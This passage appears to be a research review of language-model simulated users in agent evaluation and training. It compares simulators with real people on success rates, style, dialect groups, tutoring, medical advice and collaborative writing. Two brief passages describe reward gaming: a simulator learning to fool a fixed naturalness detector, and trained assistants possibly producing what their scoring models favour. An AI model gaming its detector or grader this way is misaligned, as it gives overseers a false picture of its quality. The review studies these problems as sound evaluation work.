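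UserLM-8b scored 80% on Pangram's scale of human authorship. It kept to the user's role 94% of the time and to its original request 95% of the time. Its F1 score for ending conversations where real users had was 64, compared with 1 for GPT-4o. When UserLM-8b brought maths and programming problems to a GPT-4o assistant, the assistant scored 57.4, compared with 74.6 when another copy of GPT-4o played the user.

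Naous and colleagues consider the lower score the more realistic estimate, but no real users did these tasks. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the required information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added extra requirements, such as a name for the function. An assistant can hardly solve a problem if the user leaves out a needed number, so some of the 17-point drop may come from the simulator's omissions rather than the assistant's trouble with natural users.

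*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated user on people's reasons as well as their messages. The 9-billion-parameter simulator first learned to predict the next human message from 21.2 million examples. It then learned from 2,155 conversations whose users had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. As a result, it writes a thought, hidden from the agent, before each message.

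In the last stage, the simulator practised on 24 tasks and received rewards for doing well. One task was to play customers showing one of 13 behaviors, such as judging the answer by a standard they never mentioned, adding requirements after the agent has made progress or refusing to clarify. In a third of these conversations, the customer behaved normally. The reward was

r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

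where e scores whether the behavior appears, p whether it comes at a sensible moment, n whether it sounds natural and c whether the customer keeps to the facts of the scenario. The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behavior instead of acting it out. With scores from 0 to 1, a customer who does everything else perfectly but contradicts the scenario still earns 0.9. That may be acceptable when the aim is to give an agent varied practice, but in an evaluation a wrong fact can spoil the task.

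MIMESIS scored 13.4 points higher on RealUserSim's five-part comparison than Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models. Agents trained with MIMESIS as the user averaged 29.5 across nine new simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. Phan and colleagues report that trained simulators also give a closer estimate of an agent's success rate with real customers. Their estimates were off by at most 10.3 percentage points, while those from every off-the-shelf model were off by at least 14.9.

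### Sounding human while keeping to the task

Prompted models usually convey the task but sound artificial, while models trained on users' messages sound natural but leave things out. Gul and colleagues tried to combine both strengths in one model, UserLM-2.0. They first gave it the same kind of training as UserLM-8b, then rewarded it for conveying the request, sounding natural and stopping at the right time. It received no reward if it copied its instruction, repeated itself or took on the assistant's role.

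To reward the simulator for sounding natural, the researchers trained a small detector to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. They retrained it every 25 steps because the simulator quickly learned to fool a fixed detector by writing fewer, longer messages. When the simulator was trained against the fixed detector, only 11% of its conversations fooled at least one of the three evaluation detectors, compared with 42% with no naturalness reward and 72% with the regularly retrained detector.

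| User | Average share of the request conveyed | Fooled at least one detector | Usable conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

A conversation counts as usable if it conveys at least 80% of the request, fools at least one detector, ends properly and has none of the basic faults. UserLM-2.0 still does poorly on long requests, and only 13% of its conversations were usable when the request had seven pieces of information. It was trained and tested only on chat, where users have no files to open or work to check.

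During training, the simulator was also given a vaguer version of the request than the one used to score it, so it had to supply some details itself. This encourages variety in open-ended chat, but in an agent test such as the keyboard task, it could lead the simulator to invent an order number.

For a task with one correct ending, a prompted model that follows a disclosure rule is usually the safer starting point, and the evaluator can then adjust its style as far as the facts allow. A trained simulator is more useful for open-ended requests, where variety matters and a missing detail doesn't make success impossible. In both cases, the evaluator should check whether each important fact came up. If the agent asked about the backlight and the simulated customer failed to mention it, the simulator made the mistake, and the evaluator should rerun the conversation. If the agent never asked, the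 evaluator should keep the conversation in the results, because discarding it would hide the failure the disclosure rule was meant to expose.

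## Simulated and real customers compared on the same tasks

Researchers can find out how much a simulated user's unnatural habits matter by replacing the simulator with people and keeping the tasks, agent and scoring the same. Two studies from early 2026 did this with τ-bench.

| | *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026) | Zhou and colleagues (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline |
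| People | Roughly 350 in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451 in the US |
| Human conversations per task | Nearly 80 | 3 |
| Simulated customers compared with people | GPT-4o | 31 models |

*Lost in Simulation* has enough conversations per task to compare groups of people, but its results depend heavily on which 18 tasks the researchers chose. Zhou and colleagues covered the whole benchmark but can conclude little about any single task.

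### How simulated customers behave

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Polite words such as "please" and "sorry" appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people (in 14.6% of messages, compared with 7.3%).

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight.

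The two also reacted differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened a booking for the wrong trip, and the participant became terse, writing "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised when the agent pointed out that a booking was for a different trip, then told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

These examples illustrate the differences but don't show how common they are. The percentages are approximate because they come from word lists and text patterns. For instance, the program counts any message containing a phrase like "on second thought" as a change of plan, whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

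*Lost in Simulation* confirms the difference in politeness. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 39% of its messages, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Its messages averaged 13.4 words, about the same as people's. Averages can be similar even when the share of very short messages differs, and the participants began with a scripted greeting that gave their email address.

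### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons in the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulated user resembles people. It is the plain average of six parts. Four of them cover behavior, and each averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. For a measure with value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

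This score is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which is 100 when the two values are equal. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness (49% and 15.3%) but only 7 for short messages (1% and 29%).

The fifth part uses the calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. If hᵢ is the success rate with people in a group i of similarly difficult tasks, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the group's share of the data, then

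calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

The index uses 100 minus this error in percentage points. The sixth part compares the survey ratings that a model and the participant each give the same conversation, and the score falls as the average gap between their answers grows.

The best of the 31 simulators was DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another.

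| Part of the index | What it covers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much the user reveals and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Uncertainty, questions, pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Success rates | 100 minus the calibration error | 88.1 | 91.9 |
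| Ratings | Agreement with participants' survey answers | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **Index** | **Average of the six** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Communication style accounts for the largest part of the gap between simulated and real customers. On success rates, DeepSeek-V3.1 matched people nearly as closely as one group of participants matched another.

More capable models did not reliably make better simulated users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

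The index is a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to predict success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 simulators, 8.1 points, which equals the average difference between groups of participants, but its index was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5 despite a calibration error of 17.2 points. Raising the calibration error from 8 to 17 points lowers the index by only 1.5, which a slightly more natural writing style can offset. Zhou and colleagues describe the index as a summary and advise reporting its parts separately.

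The behavioral parts also compare average rates, so they can miss a lack of variety. If 15% of people's messages are polite, a simulator that matches that rate gets a perfect score whether all of its customers are occasionally polite or a few are always polite.

### Success rates and ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and suggest that it arises because simulated customers volunteer information and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes.

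That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and later evidence suggests that early disclosure contributes little. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked whether seven simulated users obeyed their own instructions on tasks from the τ-bench family. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. When simulated users did this, the agent's success rate was on average 4 percentage points lower, though it was higher for some combinations of simulator and domain. In successful conversations, early disclosure saved the agent about one tool call. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can gather information should therefore check when the customer revealed each fact, because early disclosure may not change the success rate.

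Another possible reason is that people make more mistakes in playing the customer. The researchers behind *Lost in Simulation* read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and decided who had caused each failure:

| Cause of failure | With simulated customers | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

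About half of the conversations in each condition failed, so very roughly, the agent alone was to blame in 24% of conversations with simulated customers and 13% of those with people. The samples are small, and a better agent might have prevented some of the failures blamed on customers by asking another question. But a lower success rate with people doesn't necessarily mean the agent performed worse with them.

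Some simulators made the tasks harder. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models trained specifically to act as users or sound human, including UserLM-8b, than with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A simulated user can therefore lower an agent's success rate without being more realistic.

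Models also rated the agent too favorably. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It rated task success slightly lower than participants did. Both rated the same conversations, so differences in the agent's behavior can't explain the gaps.

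### A prompt that made the simulator worse

Zhou and colleagues changed GPT-5-mini's prompt to make it a less polite and forthcoming simulated customer. The new prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 across 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
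| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |

GPT-5-mini became less polite and less inclined to say everything at once, as intended. But it expressed too much uncertainty, and it showed less emotion even though the prompt had asked for frustration.

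The 6.3-point fall in the index is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 4 of those points come from the component that scores reactions to errors, which depends on words that are rare in these conversations. The difference between 1.3% and 0.7% of messages is probably only a few messages across 50 conversations. The increase in calibration error is more worrying for anyone who wants to predict success rates, though 50 tasks is a small sample for measuring it.

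Researchers have since found the same problem with more elaborate methods. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as a plain simulated customer, the agent's success rate differed from that by 21 percentage points. Adding the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* made the customer seem far more human to a classifier but increased the gap to 34 points. Profiles taken from real chats increased it to 32.

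Kantharuban and Mueller's own method generates the customer's persona from a compressed representation of a recorded conversation, and it reduced the gap to 12 points. With GPT-5.4 Mini, it did no better than the plain simulator, which was already within 9 points. An evaluator who adds personas should therefore compare success rates again, even if the conversations read more naturally.

### Changing only the simulator

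An agent's score can depend noticeably on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same GPT-4o agent did all 115 retail tasks with four different simulated customers, three times each:

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The lowest and highest rates differ by almost 9 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was at most 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

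The newer comparison by Jain and Sandhu found a wider range. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, average success across four domains ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which of seven models played the customer. On the retail tasks, success ranged from 58.8% with GPT-5.4-mini to 88.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each simulator did each task only once, but a range of 30 points on 114 tasks is far too large to be noise. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the effect of the switch for an improvement in the agent. No people took part, so the results can't show which simulator gave the most accurate estimate.

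### Do simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks?

The human comparison in *Lost in Simulation* uses 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. To set the levels, the researchers ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer, then grouped the tasks by the number of successful runs, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each level, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design.

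US participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, 4.8 points less than simulated users. This gap is smaller than the calibration error of 15.1 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the overall rate. The largest errors were on tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, where people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, where people succeeded 39.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that simulated users underestimate an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

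The first half of this conclusion has a problem, because the same five runs determined both a task's difficulty and its simulated success rate. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not from the study. If a task's true success rate with the simulated customer is 20%, the chance that the agent fails all five runs is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Some tasks at the 0% level were probably there through such bad luck, and their success rates would rise in a second set of runs, whether people or the same simulator played the customer.

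The size of this effect depends on how common different true success rates are. If all rates from 0% to 100% are equally common, tasks with k successes in five runs have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7, which is about 14% for tasks with no successes. So even if the simulator matched people perfectly, people would succeed on average on about 14% of the "0%" tasks, nearly half of the observed 30.8%.

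For tasks with three successes, the formula gives 4/7, or about 57%, so luck in choosing the tasks would explain only 3 of the 21 points between 60% and 39%. Even 3 points is probably too many. GPT-4o's average success rate on all the retail tasks was 68%, so a second set of runs would tend to move the success rate on these tasks up from 60% towards that average.

However, each level had only three tasks, and so few can be unrepresentative. Under the same assumption, if the simulator were perfect, the human success rate at this level would still be 39% or lower about one time in twenty. The overestimate on moderate tasks is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

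The calibration error of 15.1 points should be read with the same caution. It shouldn't be compared with zero, because this way of choosing tasks would give even a perfect simulator an expected error of about 9 points. Researchers can easily avoid the problem by running the simulator again after choosing the tasks and comparing only the new runs with people.

The same luck affects a test in which the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The researchers took this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt, but about 11 would be expected to move if they had repeated the five runs per task with the original prompt.

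### Differences between groups of users

The participants in *Lost in Simulation* included White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Participants described their own race and everyday English. The study also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
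|---|---|---|
| US, all | 45.2% | 15.1 points |
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

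Speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often than speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where African American Vernacular English speakers succeeded 33.4% of the time and Standard American English speakers 52.1%, although the former group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant.

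The simulated results are the same for every group, so calibration errors differ only because people's results do. The calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the overall simulated and real success rates. That gap is about 10.6 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (50% simulated, 39.4% real) and less than one point for speakers of Standard American English. The higher calibration error therefore largely reflects the lower success rate and isn't separate evidence of a problem. But a company that tested this agent only with simulated customers would have seen a 50% success rate and no sign that some of its customers were getting much worse results.

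The agent more often took the right kind of action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item, when it worked with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group). The study doesn't establish why. The agent may have misunderstood their messages, or they may have given different details. Because the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, the comparison can't isolate the effect of dialect. Researchers could test that effect directly by giving the agent the same messages written in both dialects.

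Giving the simulated customer a nationality did not reliably reduce the calibration error. Adding a typical first name and a city lowered the error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed it for Nigeria. The tasks were also sorted into new difficulty levels each time, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. An evaluator who needs to know how an agent serves a particular group still has to recruit people from that group.

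### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues report that simulators mostly make agents look better than they are, while *Lost in Simulation* reports errors in both directions, but the two sets of results are more similar than these summaries suggest.

In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated success rate at the 0% level could only be too low, because the rate with people cannot be below zero. The published figures imply that it was too high at every other level. If the six levels have about equal weight, their gaps total 6 × 15.1, or 90.6 points. The 0% and 60% levels account for 51.8 of these, leaving 38.8 for the other four. Given the 4.8-point difference in overall success, the simulated rates must exceed the human ones by a net 38.6 points across those four levels. That is almost all of the 38.8 points, so nearly all of the error at those levels must be overestimation.

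Zhou and colleagues also measured difficulty differently, using the agent's average success across all 31 simulators, so chance failures with one simulator hardly affected the measure. This may be one reason GPT-4o, the simulated customer in both human comparisons, had a calibration error of only 9.6 points in their study.

The studies differ in other ways that could affect the size of the error. Zhou and colleagues used a much stronger agent and kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role well, which probably removed some failures caused by participants. *Lost in Simulation* describes no such screening, and its researchers had deleted names and personality traits from the instructions. The 18 tasks were spread evenly over the difficulty levels, so hard tasks had more weight than they do in the full retail set, where GPT-4o's simulated success rate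 was 68%. Its 45.2% success rate with US participants therefore does not estimate how often it would succeed with people on ordinary retail tasks.

### Role-play, single agents and older models

Participants in both studies were playing a role. They could fail a task by forgetting part of their instructions, whereas real customers rarely forget details such as which thermostat they own. But real customers may be vaguer than any written instruction, and they have more reason to get angry when a refund goes wrong. The success rate with role-players could therefore be higher or lower than the rate with real customers, and neither study can show which.

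The live study in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tried to make role-play more natural. Its interface revealed facts to participants gradually during the conversation, so they could not paste the whole instruction into their first message, and a panel reminded them what they had already said. However, a language model also suggested what they might say next, so some of their behavior may have come from the model.

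Both human comparisons also used a single agent, so neither can show whether testing with a simulator would identify the right agent from several. Zhou and colleagues repeated their simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulators kept nearly the same order on the User-Sim Index. This suggests the index doesn't depend much on the agent. But the index ranks simulators, not agents, and no people talked to the second agent.

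Newer simulated customers have since superseded those in both studies, but the latest results don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In October 2026, Phan and colleagues reported agent success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the customers, around 20 percentage points above the 63.6% with people. The simulator they trained, MIMESIS, had a calibration error of 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 to 20.8 for those three models. It did not write more like a person, however, scoring 51.8 on communication style, slightly below GPT-5.5's 55.2.

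These figures need checking, because Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, while the 63.6% matches the rate Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If the simulated conversations used the newer agent, some of the 20-point gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers. MIMESIS's low calibration error would also be less impressive, because a simulator that made tasks too hard could have offset the agent's improvement. A few hundred new conversations between people and GPT-5.5 would settle the question.

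## Simulated and real partners in tutoring, writing, medical advice and games

Each simulated customer in τ-bench has a fixed goal, and a program can check whether the agent met it. A student who half understands a maths problem, or a writer with only a rough idea for an article, is harder to simulate, and often only that person can say whether the session helped. Studies of these tasks suggest that tests with simulated partners can detect large differences between assistants but often miss small ones. These tests are least reliable when the result depends on the mistakes people make.

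### Tutoring and writing

Dou and colleagues used SimulatorArena, the 909 conversations from which they built their user profiles, to test how well simulated users predict people's ratings. In these conversations, 107 participants worked with nine assistants, all 2024 models, on maths problems or documents such as emails, stories and blog posts. Participants chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 after each conversation. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes.

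GPT-4o then played each participant in a new conversation with the same assistant on the same task, and a later version of GPT-4o rated the assistant. The plain simulator was given only the task and some background, and reasoned before writing each message. The best tutoring profile added a description of how the student interacted, and the best writing profile also covered the person's knowledge, preferences and writing style. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings at three levels of averaging.

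| What the ratings compare | Tutoring, plain | Tutoring, best profile | Writing, plain | Writing, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations (427 and 459) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 9 assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the results for the 27 groups. Each group combines one assistant with one difficulty level or type of document, and averages about 16 conversations. This averaging removes much of the large variation between people. In 42% of the 186 pairs of participants who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, the two ratings were more than a point apart. A correlation of 0.77 across groups therefore doesn't mean that the simulator can predict how a particular student will rate a particular session. For single conversations, the profiles helped only a little.

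The profiles did not help to rank the nine tutors. The plain simulator already put them in almost the same order as people did, and the difference between 0.97 and 0.88 amounts to a few tutors changing places. For writing, both simulators ranked the assistants poorly, but the human order was uncertain because people's average ratings of seven of the nine assistants were between 8.45 and 8.82. People rated the other two clearly worse, and both simulators also rated them lower. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which gives more weight to such large gaps, was 0.92 for the plain writing simulator and 0.93 for the one with full profiles.

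Some of the remaining error comes from the model rater. Its ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing, over the same 27 groups. Replacing the person with a simulated user therefore lowered the correlation by a further 0.06 in tutoring and 0.19 in writing.

The correlations may overstate how well the simulator would predict new users' ratings, because each profile came from the same conversation whose rating the simulator was predicting. If a tutor's bad explanation frustrated a student, the profile describes a frustrated student. The simulated student then reacts the same way to the same tutor, which leads the rater to give the tutor a lower score. The prediction is correct partly because the profile already contained the real student's reaction.

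A new user has no earlier conversations, so an evaluator has to use other people's profiles. Dou and colleagues did this when they compared 18 assistants using one fixed set of profiles, but they had no human ratings of the newer assistants to check the results against. Their data would allow a fairer test because participants averaged six or seven conversations per task. Researchers could build a profile from one conversation and use it to predict the same person's ratings in the others.

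Dou and colleagues also tried about ten versions of the simulator and chose the best on the same conversations, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. In tutoring, the full profile reached only 0.65, barely above the plain simulator. In writing, telling the plain simulator the length of the person's messages raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.71. This much simpler change worked as well as the full profile, so an evaluator with few recorded conversations should probably try it first.

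When 18 assistants were compared using the writing simulator, 17 got average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, and the other got 5.57. Such a test would be enough to identify a badly broken assistant but would be little use for choosing between two good ones.

A simulated conversation with a profile cost 9 cents in tutoring and 10 cents in writing, compared with $5.33 and $6.50 for a human one. Even the most expensive simulator cost less than 3% as much as people. The project spent about $10,000 on the human conversations and about $50,000 on model fees, most of which went into building and comparing simulators, so the saving depends on how often others reuse the result.

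### Question answering

*ChatBench* uses 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Every question has a correct answer, so the researchers could compare accuracy instead of ratings. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Half had to try each question themselves before they could chat with the model, and the others could chat immediately. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

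The researchers also gave each question to the models directly, 50 times. When a model had to reply with a single letter, as benchmarks often require, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely reduced the gap to 10 points. But across individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and that of people using it was only about 0.45. It would have been about 0.9 if people had simply reproduced the model's accuracy.

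The results without users could have led a firm choosing between the two models to greatly overestimate GPT-4o's advantage. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when each worked alone. When people used the models, its lead was 9 points if they went straight to the model and 5 points if they tried the question themselves first.

The conversations help explain why. Only 34% followed the pattern assumed in benchmarks, in which the person enters the question almost exactly as written and accepts the model's answer. More than 300 conversations ended in a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. In 36% of these, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the person chose another. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. People had often asked a slightly different question or left out a number.

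People also corrected some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's. When participants tried a question first, the chat led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to abandon 10% of their right ones.

A simulated user has to reproduce the badly worded questions and the corrections. The researchers tested a simulator, built on GPT-4o, that writes an opening message and then either continues the conversation or chooses an answer. They compared a prompted version with one fine-tuned on the human conversations about 237 of the questions. Each version then held ten conversations about each of the other 159 questions. The researchers compared the simulators with people on those of the 159 questions that at least five participants had answered.

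| Way of predicting people's accuracy | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: average error | Llama: correlation | Llama: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Prompted simulator from earlier research | 0.50 | 18 points | 0.43 | 22 points |
| The researchers' simulator, prompted | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| The same simulator, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

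Fine-tuning clearly improved the simulator, which had overestimated people's accuracy because it didn't make the mistakes people make. The test with no user at all, in the first row, is harder to beat. For Llama, both prompted simulators predicted people's accuracy worse than that test did, and the fine-tuned one raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Evaluators should always include such a baseline, because a simulator that can't beat it takes extra compute without adding information.

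The simulator's training and test conversations involved the same two models. The results therefore show that it can handle new questions, but not that it can predict how people would do with a new model, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know.

### Medical advice

People asking about their health have to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the reply and choose what to do. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested these steps with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

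| Who worked on the scenarios | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. Some participants described their symptoms incompletely. Others got a correct suggestion from the model but left it out of their final answer.

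The researchers repeated the test with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named relevant conditions more often than people did, and their results did not predict where real participants would fail. One likely reason is that a model with the scenario in its prompt can report every symptom in order and recognise the important part of a long reply. An evaluator could partly test this by giving the simulated patient less complete information, but that would not reproduce the cases where people were shown the right answer and didn't use it.

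The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer advice. The study is still a strong argument for testing a medical assistant with people before release, because both cheaper tests, the model alone and the simulated patient, overestimated how well the models would do with real people.

### Training an assistant and letting people judge it

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, which provides another way to test the simulators. If a simulator behaves enough like a person, an assistant that learns to work with it should also work better with people.

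Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. Ordinary training rewards each reply by itself, so a complete draft scores better than a question about the intended tone. *CollabLLM* instead judges a reply by what happens next. GPT-4o mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the program scores the whole exchange:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + model's rating

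The task score might measure how close the finished document is to a target article. The second term penalises long conversations, with λ setting the size of the penalty. A language model also rates the assistant's interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward for the reply is the average score over several simulated continuations. A question can therefore receive a higher reward than a draft if the user's answer leads to a better document.

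With simulated users, the trained assistant scored 18.5% higher on the tasks than the better of two untrained versions, and 46.3% higher on interactivity. On the document task alone, interactivity rose by 48% but the task score rose by only 5%. In a later study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original Llama, the trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The simulation therefore correctly predicted the direction of the improvement.

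The simulation was less successful with the third assistant, a version of Llama prompted to ask questions. In simulated document sessions, this version produced about 12% less text than the original, which suggests less work for the user. But real users spent 15.6% less time with the trained assistant than with the prompted one, and 10.4% less than with the original, so the prompted one must have taken about 6% longer than the original. One participant complained that the prompted assistant kept asking the same questions. An evaluator who used simulated text length to estimate effort would have ranked the prompted and original versions in the wrong order, although the 6% difference could be chance with roughly 67 people per assistant, and text and time are different measures.

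*CollabLLM* used only one kind of simulated user, so it can't show how much the choice of simulator matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026) tested this by training copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, and changing only the simulator. For some copies, the simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. For another, it was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

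In the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each turn they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants over at least five turns. The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, and had other models judge the replies.

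| The assistant practised with | Score with the prompted simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| The prompted simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Tests with the prompted simulator alone would have shown a 20-point improvement from either kind of training. But people saw no improvement in the assistant trained with that simulator. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, both to the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and to the one trained with the prompted simulator (57.3%).

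Testing each assistant with a simulator it hadn't trained with gave a better warning. With the fine-tuned simulator, the first trained assistant scored almost 10 points below the second. The order was the same with another simulator, which was fine-tuned on later conversations and never used in training. But with both simulators, the first trained assistant still scored about 12 points above the untrained one, an improvement that people didn't notice. The models that assigned these scores had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those models score highly.

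Starting the prompted simulator from a real person's opening message raised the trained assistant's win rate on WildBench from 55.4% to 59.9%, and adding personas such as an impatient user raised it to 61.3%. Using a larger model for the prompted simulator made no significant difference, but enlarging the fine-tuned one from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. The researchers didn't test any of these versions with people. WildBench may also favour the fine-tuned simulators, because its requests and their training data both come from WildChat.

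The benefit depended on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the simplest prompted simulator. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths and coding. Maths and coding problems usually have a right answer, so the assistant's ability to solve them probably matters more than its experience with users.

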